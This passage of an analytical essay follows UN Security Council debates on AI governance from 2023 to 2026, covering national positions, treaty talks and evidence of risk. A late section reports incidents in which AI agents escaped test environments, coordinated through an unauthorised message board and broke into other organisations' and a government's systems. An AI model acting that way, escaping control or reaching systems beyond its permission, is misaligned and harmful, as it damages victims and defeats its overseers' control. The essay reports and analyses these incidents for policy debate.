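| Albania | Update existing rules and set clear lines of responsibility | Help to promote standards and assess risks |

Ecuador's ambassador, Pérez Loose, called most strongly for legally binding rules. He said that ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient" and that governments should prohibit autonomous weapons wherever they could not ensure enough human control. He also told the Council about the alignment problem, the difficulty of ensuring that an AI system's goals serve people rather than harm them. Apart from Zeng, almost no other speaker came as close to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

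Gonçalves told members that only humans had written his speech. He said Mozambique supported negotiating a treaty "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk. The United Nations' press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omitted this condition and reported his remark as if such evidence already existed. His position is a reasonable compromise between governments that fear catastrophe and those that doubt it, but somebody must judge when the evidence is good enough. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so one that governments start only after they have proof may come too late.

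Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, came closest to reconciling Cleverly's position with Brazil's. She said the Council had a duty to watch for threats from AI but should be guided by the Assembly's work on the law. She also described a prototype AI tool that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich was building to help the UN's crisis centre analyse information, and which might eventually protect civilians and peacekeepers.

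### Russia's objection

Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, spoke last and was the only speaker to question why the Council was holding the meeting. He said the unknowns about AI were "far more numerous than the knowns", and that Britain's concept note contained no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security, only a list of technological trends "that can be applied to any area one wants".

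Polyanskiy was partly right about Woodward's note, which dealt mostly with what AI "could" do rather than harm it had already done. But ceasefires, sanctions and peacekeeping are the Council's ordinary business, and the note gave a use or a danger of AI for each. Guterres had also just told members that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting the UN's peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. Guterres gave no example, and Polyanskiy turned to a chatbot instead of asking him for one.

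#### The chatbot's answer

Polyanskiy said he had asked "artificial intelligence itself" whether AI threatened international peace and security. According to the answer he read out, AI could pose "certain threats" but also have a positive impact. The answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons that might use force without direct human involvement, and disinformation. He concluded that attempts to establish a general link between AI and threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and that artificial intelligence "agrees with us".

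It did not, because all three items on the list are threats to security, and the second describes machines that might make armed conflicts worse. Perhaps Polyanskiy was joking, or perhaps he meant that the answer was as vague as the concept note. The second reading would make his argument consistent, but a danger can be real even if it is described vaguely.

The chatbot's answer could not have settled the matter for Britain either. Chatbots produce likely text based on what people have written, so the answer mainly shows that these worries were common by 2023. Zeng had warned the Council about an hour earlier that these systems understand nothing.

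#### Other forums and Western misuse

Polyanskiy's better argument was that governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and cybersecurity in a General Assembly working group open to every state. He thought duplicating this work would be counterproductive, and said that experts first had to establish what the risks were, which was "likely to take years". But neither forum dealt with AI that helps people make biological weapons, or with AI's effects on peacekeeping, and a two-hour briefing without a decision was unlikely to interfere with their work. The wait he proposed would also do harm if the technology changed faster than experts could study it, as Guterres and the Emirati minister both expected.

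He then argued that the main danger came from the West. He said American intelligence services interfered with technology companies, tracked users and shaped what social networks removed. He also accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of permitting calls to kill Russians. In March 2022 Meta had temporarily let users in some countries call for violence against the Russian invaders of Ukraine, but it still forbade credible threats against Russian civilians. Meta's managers made that decision about the company's speech rules, and it had little to do with AI.

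The accusation also undercut his opening claim, because if Western governments and companies use algorithms to spread disinformation and hatred between nations, then AI does affect international security. France's ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, had earlier blamed Russia for a similar threat, citing the disinformation that accompanied its war against Ukraine.

Polyanskiy spent longer than most speakers on inequality. He said that 89 per cent of Europeans had internet access, compared with only 25 per cent of people in low-income countries, and that a smartphone in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa cost more than 40 per cent of an average monthly income. Like China and Mozambique, he made the fair point that countries without phones and internet access will gain little from AI. His figures support this, though they don't measure access to AI itself.

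Russia wanted states to take over the lead on rules from companies, and it opposed any "supranational" body to oversee AI. This was a direct answer to Guterres, but the body he proposed would not necessarily have stood above governments. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under agreements that states have signed. Polyanskiy also rejected rules that one country imposes beyond its borders. He did not name the American chip controls, which would be an example. Russia's contribution was a code of ethics for AI that its large technology companies had drawn up. Polyanskiy said the code created no legal obligations.

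## Where the positions part, and what has happened since

In July 2023, Russia questioned whether AI belongs in the Security Council, who should write the rules for it, and whether anyone knew enough about the danger to act. Governments were still arguing about all three questions in December 2026. Russia has largely kept its position, but the United States has reversed its own, which probably matters more because several of the leading AI companies are American.

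### Does AI belong in the Council?

Britain and France treat AI as another threat to peace that the Council has to keep up with. Russia thinks that AI concerns every state and that the Council's fifteen members should not take over the subject.

Antony Blinken, then the US Secretary of State, chaired the next formal meeting on AI on 19 December 2024. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he went further than Cleverly had, saying that members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, replied that his government did not regard the Council as "the appropriate platform". In 2023 his deputy, Polyanskiy, had complained that nobody had shown a link between AI and threats to peace. Nebenzia instead said that AI was a global issue, and that world leaders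 at a summit in September 2024 had already sketched out how the UN would handle it, without giving the Council a role. His objection is about who has the right to decide, so more evidence of danger does not answer it.

The American position had reversed by 24 September 2025, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired an open debate at which countries outside the Council could also speak. Donald Trump had by then replaced Joe Biden. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes the American representative as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, took nearly the opposite view and said the Council could lead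 in developing rules for AI in armed conflict. Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, warned of chemical and biological weapons within easy reach of "malign actors". Like Cleverly, he asked the Council for no particular decision.

France chose a narrower subject when its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. These risks included loss of human control, which Cleverly had left out of his speech. The guests were Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*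 (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make it the Council's business. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On 24 November 2026 the Council held another open debate, on resolving conflicts while AI and drones change how wars are fought. Guterres told members that wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that parties "that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He also said the Council had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising the world.

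#### What the Council has adopted

The Council still appears to have adopted nothing binding on AI. In October 2024 it issued a presidential statement promising to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect peace and security. Russia must have accepted that text, but it commits the Council to little. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, but not Britain, issued a statement on AI in their own names. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the statement's careful wording to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

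Council members can find it hard to agree on even a passing reference to technology. In September 2026 they prepared a presidential statement on terrorism, the first in five years, after reportedly tense talks that were partly about new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The most practical step so far is the Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues. It resembles the working group that Yi Zeng proposed in 2023, though there is no evidence that the idea came from him.

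New York University's Center on International Cooperation examined this record in a report of 9 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the Council knows about the risks and opportunities of AI but lacks the means to deal with either. It identifies five gaps:

- Members have no structured access to technical expertise on the risks.
- The Council does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
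- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm done with AI.
- Nobody has properly worked out when AI would contribute to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the finding that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

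The gap in establishing responsibility may be the most serious. If an AI agent running on rented computers in a third country shut down a power grid, Council members would need to know who had launched it before they could decide whom to punish. The Council has mostly dealt with governments and armed groups that it could identify.

The Center recommends regular briefings and wants the experts who already monitor sanctions and conflicts to report on AI as well. It does not recommend a new Council body, because the permanent members would not agree to one. If a sanctions panel reported on AI and members found the information useful, Russia could hardly maintain that AI has no place in the Council's ordinary work. Its objection to fifteen states writing general rules for 193 would still stand, and Brazil and Ghana made much the same point in 2023.

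### Who should write the rules?

Most of the UN's texts on AI since 2023 have come from the General Assembly. In 2024 it adopted two non-binding resolutions by consensus: an American one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. In December 2024 it adopted a third non-binding resolution, on military AI, after 165 states supported the draft. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the Secretary-General then published his first report on military AI, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026.

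Smaller groups of governments have been more willing to make commitments. Blinken told the Council that nearly 60 governments had joined the American-led guidelines on military use of AI, which DeLaurentis had promoted in 2023. He also said that the European Union, the United States and nine other countries had signed the first international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is binding, but few governments had signed it, and they wrote it outside the UN.

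#### How much of Guterres's body exists

Guterres had wanted a UN entity and named the nuclear inspectors, the aviation standards body and the climate science panel as models. He first appointed a 39-member advisory board for one year. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That September, Guterres told the Council that the panel and the dialogue would connect science with policy and "provide every country a seat at the table", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

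Much like the climate panel, the AI panel gives governments a common account of the evidence. In September 2026 it published a briefing on AI agents that had escaped from their tests. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither body can set technical standards that states must follow, or inspect companies or data centres. Guterres got perhaps a third of what he had described, the part governments find easiest to accept.

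His later requests suggest as much. In November 2026 he was still asking for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and for a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight". Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he gave countries a year to develop such a framework.

#### The missed deadline on weapons

Guterres also demanded a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by a deadline that governments will not meet. In September 2025 he still wanted it concluded within a year or so. By 16 November 2026 he was asking states only to "move towards negotiating" one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*.

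He was addressing the conference in Geneva that ended without a mandate to negotiate a ban. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 nations wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. At the start of the week, a majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

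Løvold favours a treaty, but the Associated Press reached a similar conclusion in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Reuters's headline was more hopeful. The difference depends on whether an "instrument" that might not be binding counts as regulation.

The outcome weakens one of Russia's better arguments, that the Council should leave autonomous weapons to the experts working under this convention. Polyanskiy made that argument to the Council in 2023 and Nebenzia repeated it in 2024. Russia then held up the conference's agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last. Russia may have good reasons to prefer this forum, but the preference is hard to believe when Russia stops the forum from reaching a result.

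#### The three powers in 2023 and 2026

The table compares the American, Chinese and Russian positions in July 2023 with what the three governments told the Council in September 2026. Most of the 2026 column is based on *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the meeting.

| Country | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Welcomed talks in the Council on "when and how to take action" against misuse | Opposed any drift towards global governance; said rapid progress was no reason to pause |
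| China | Wanted the UN to coordinate, and humans to be able to pause AI | Called for more cooperation, with equal weight on development and security |
| Russia | Opposed a "supranational" body and wanted experts to study the risks first | Put human control first, but wanted each state to decide on the controls and governments to negotiate by consensus |

Washington and Moscow now agree, for different reasons, that states should keep control of their own AI rules. Russia has long complained that the United States writes rules for others and exempts itself, while Trump is protecting America's lead in AI. The day before the French meeting, he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that America was ahead of China "by a lot", according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*.

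China's position has changed least. In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the UN should become "the main channel for global AI governance", and he repeated Zhang's complaint about small cliques. China gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States is sure to refuse. An offer to let outsiders examine Chinese models would be a better test of its position, but Fu did not make one in that speech.

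Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, US and Chinese officials directly discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation later listed a narrow deal on incidents among that week's main developments. It also found that 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate had mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. Private talks between the two governments with the most advanced AI industries may therefore achieve more than speeches by the other 191.

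On 30 November 2026 Britain again looked outside the Council, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 has an advantage over a forum limited to allies because it includes the United States, China and Russia, but most developing countries have no seat of their own.

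This disagreement is partly about fairness, which no experiment will resolve, but it also depends on a technical problem. Governments that distrust each other will accept limits on AI only if they can check that the others are keeping to them. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that researchers were working on ways to do this through both software and hardware. If those methods work, the choice of forum will matter less, because an agreement among rivals could survive without goodwill. Otherwise, even a text that all 193 states had approved would depend on promises that other governments could not verify.

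### Was the danger well enough established?

Polyanskiy had expected experts to need years to establish the risks, and his doubts still had some support in December 2024. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council that month that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", and that existing systems "cannot really reason or plan". Meta gave its models away and LeCun was asking governments not to hinder that, but he was also describing what many researchers saw at the time.

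The evidence looked very different by the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the closed environments where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The UN's scientific panel found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the French meeting, Australia's Prime Minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

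Bengio told the Council that the agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to advertise their products. That suspicion is generally reasonable but does not fit this case well, because the victim kept its own record of the attack and its chief executive was among the speakers.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models: they ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. The result shows that they can carry out this kind of attack in those conditions, which an earlier OpenAI model had never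 managed, but not that they would defeat a well-defended bank.

These findings settle part of what Polyanskiy doubted by showing that AI can now carry out serious cyberattacks and that developers can lose control of it in practice. His other doubts remain open, since none of the incidents involved a biological weapon or brought two states closer to war. Before the French meeting, a European diplomat said the key question was whether algorithms "interacting with each other" might one day trigger a war, a possibility that is still conjecture.

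Events in 2026 also don't make up for the thin evidence that Britain offered in 2023. But Britain was asking only for a two-hour discussion, which required almost nothing of the Council's members, so a plausible danger was enough to justify it. A binding limit on what companies may build would have needed a much stronger case. Polyanskiy's timetable was roughly right, as the clearest evidence took about three years to appear. That counts against his advice to wait, because governments that had followed it would have had no testing institutes and no scientific panel when the agents escaped.

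#### Evidence of risk and the choice of body

The July break-in is not a strong reason for the Security Council to act, because an American company's agents attacked another American company and American authorities could deal with both. The Australian case is closer to the Council's business because it crossed a border and involved a government, but Australia could take it up with Washington without going through the Council.

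An institution other than the Security Council, such as a technical agency, could do most of what the guests asked for, and it would need engineers far more than the power to impose sanctions. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting it. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for warning others about weaknesses. Delangue suggested making companies share the full record of what their agents do. Amodei asked for common tests and for ways to verify that states keep their commitments, which develops the request his colleague Jack Clark made in 2023.

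Amodei's remaining proposal fits the Council better. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Council could add AI duties to those in resolution 1540 without claiming authority over the whole technology. The addition would pass only if neither Russia nor the United States vetoed it.
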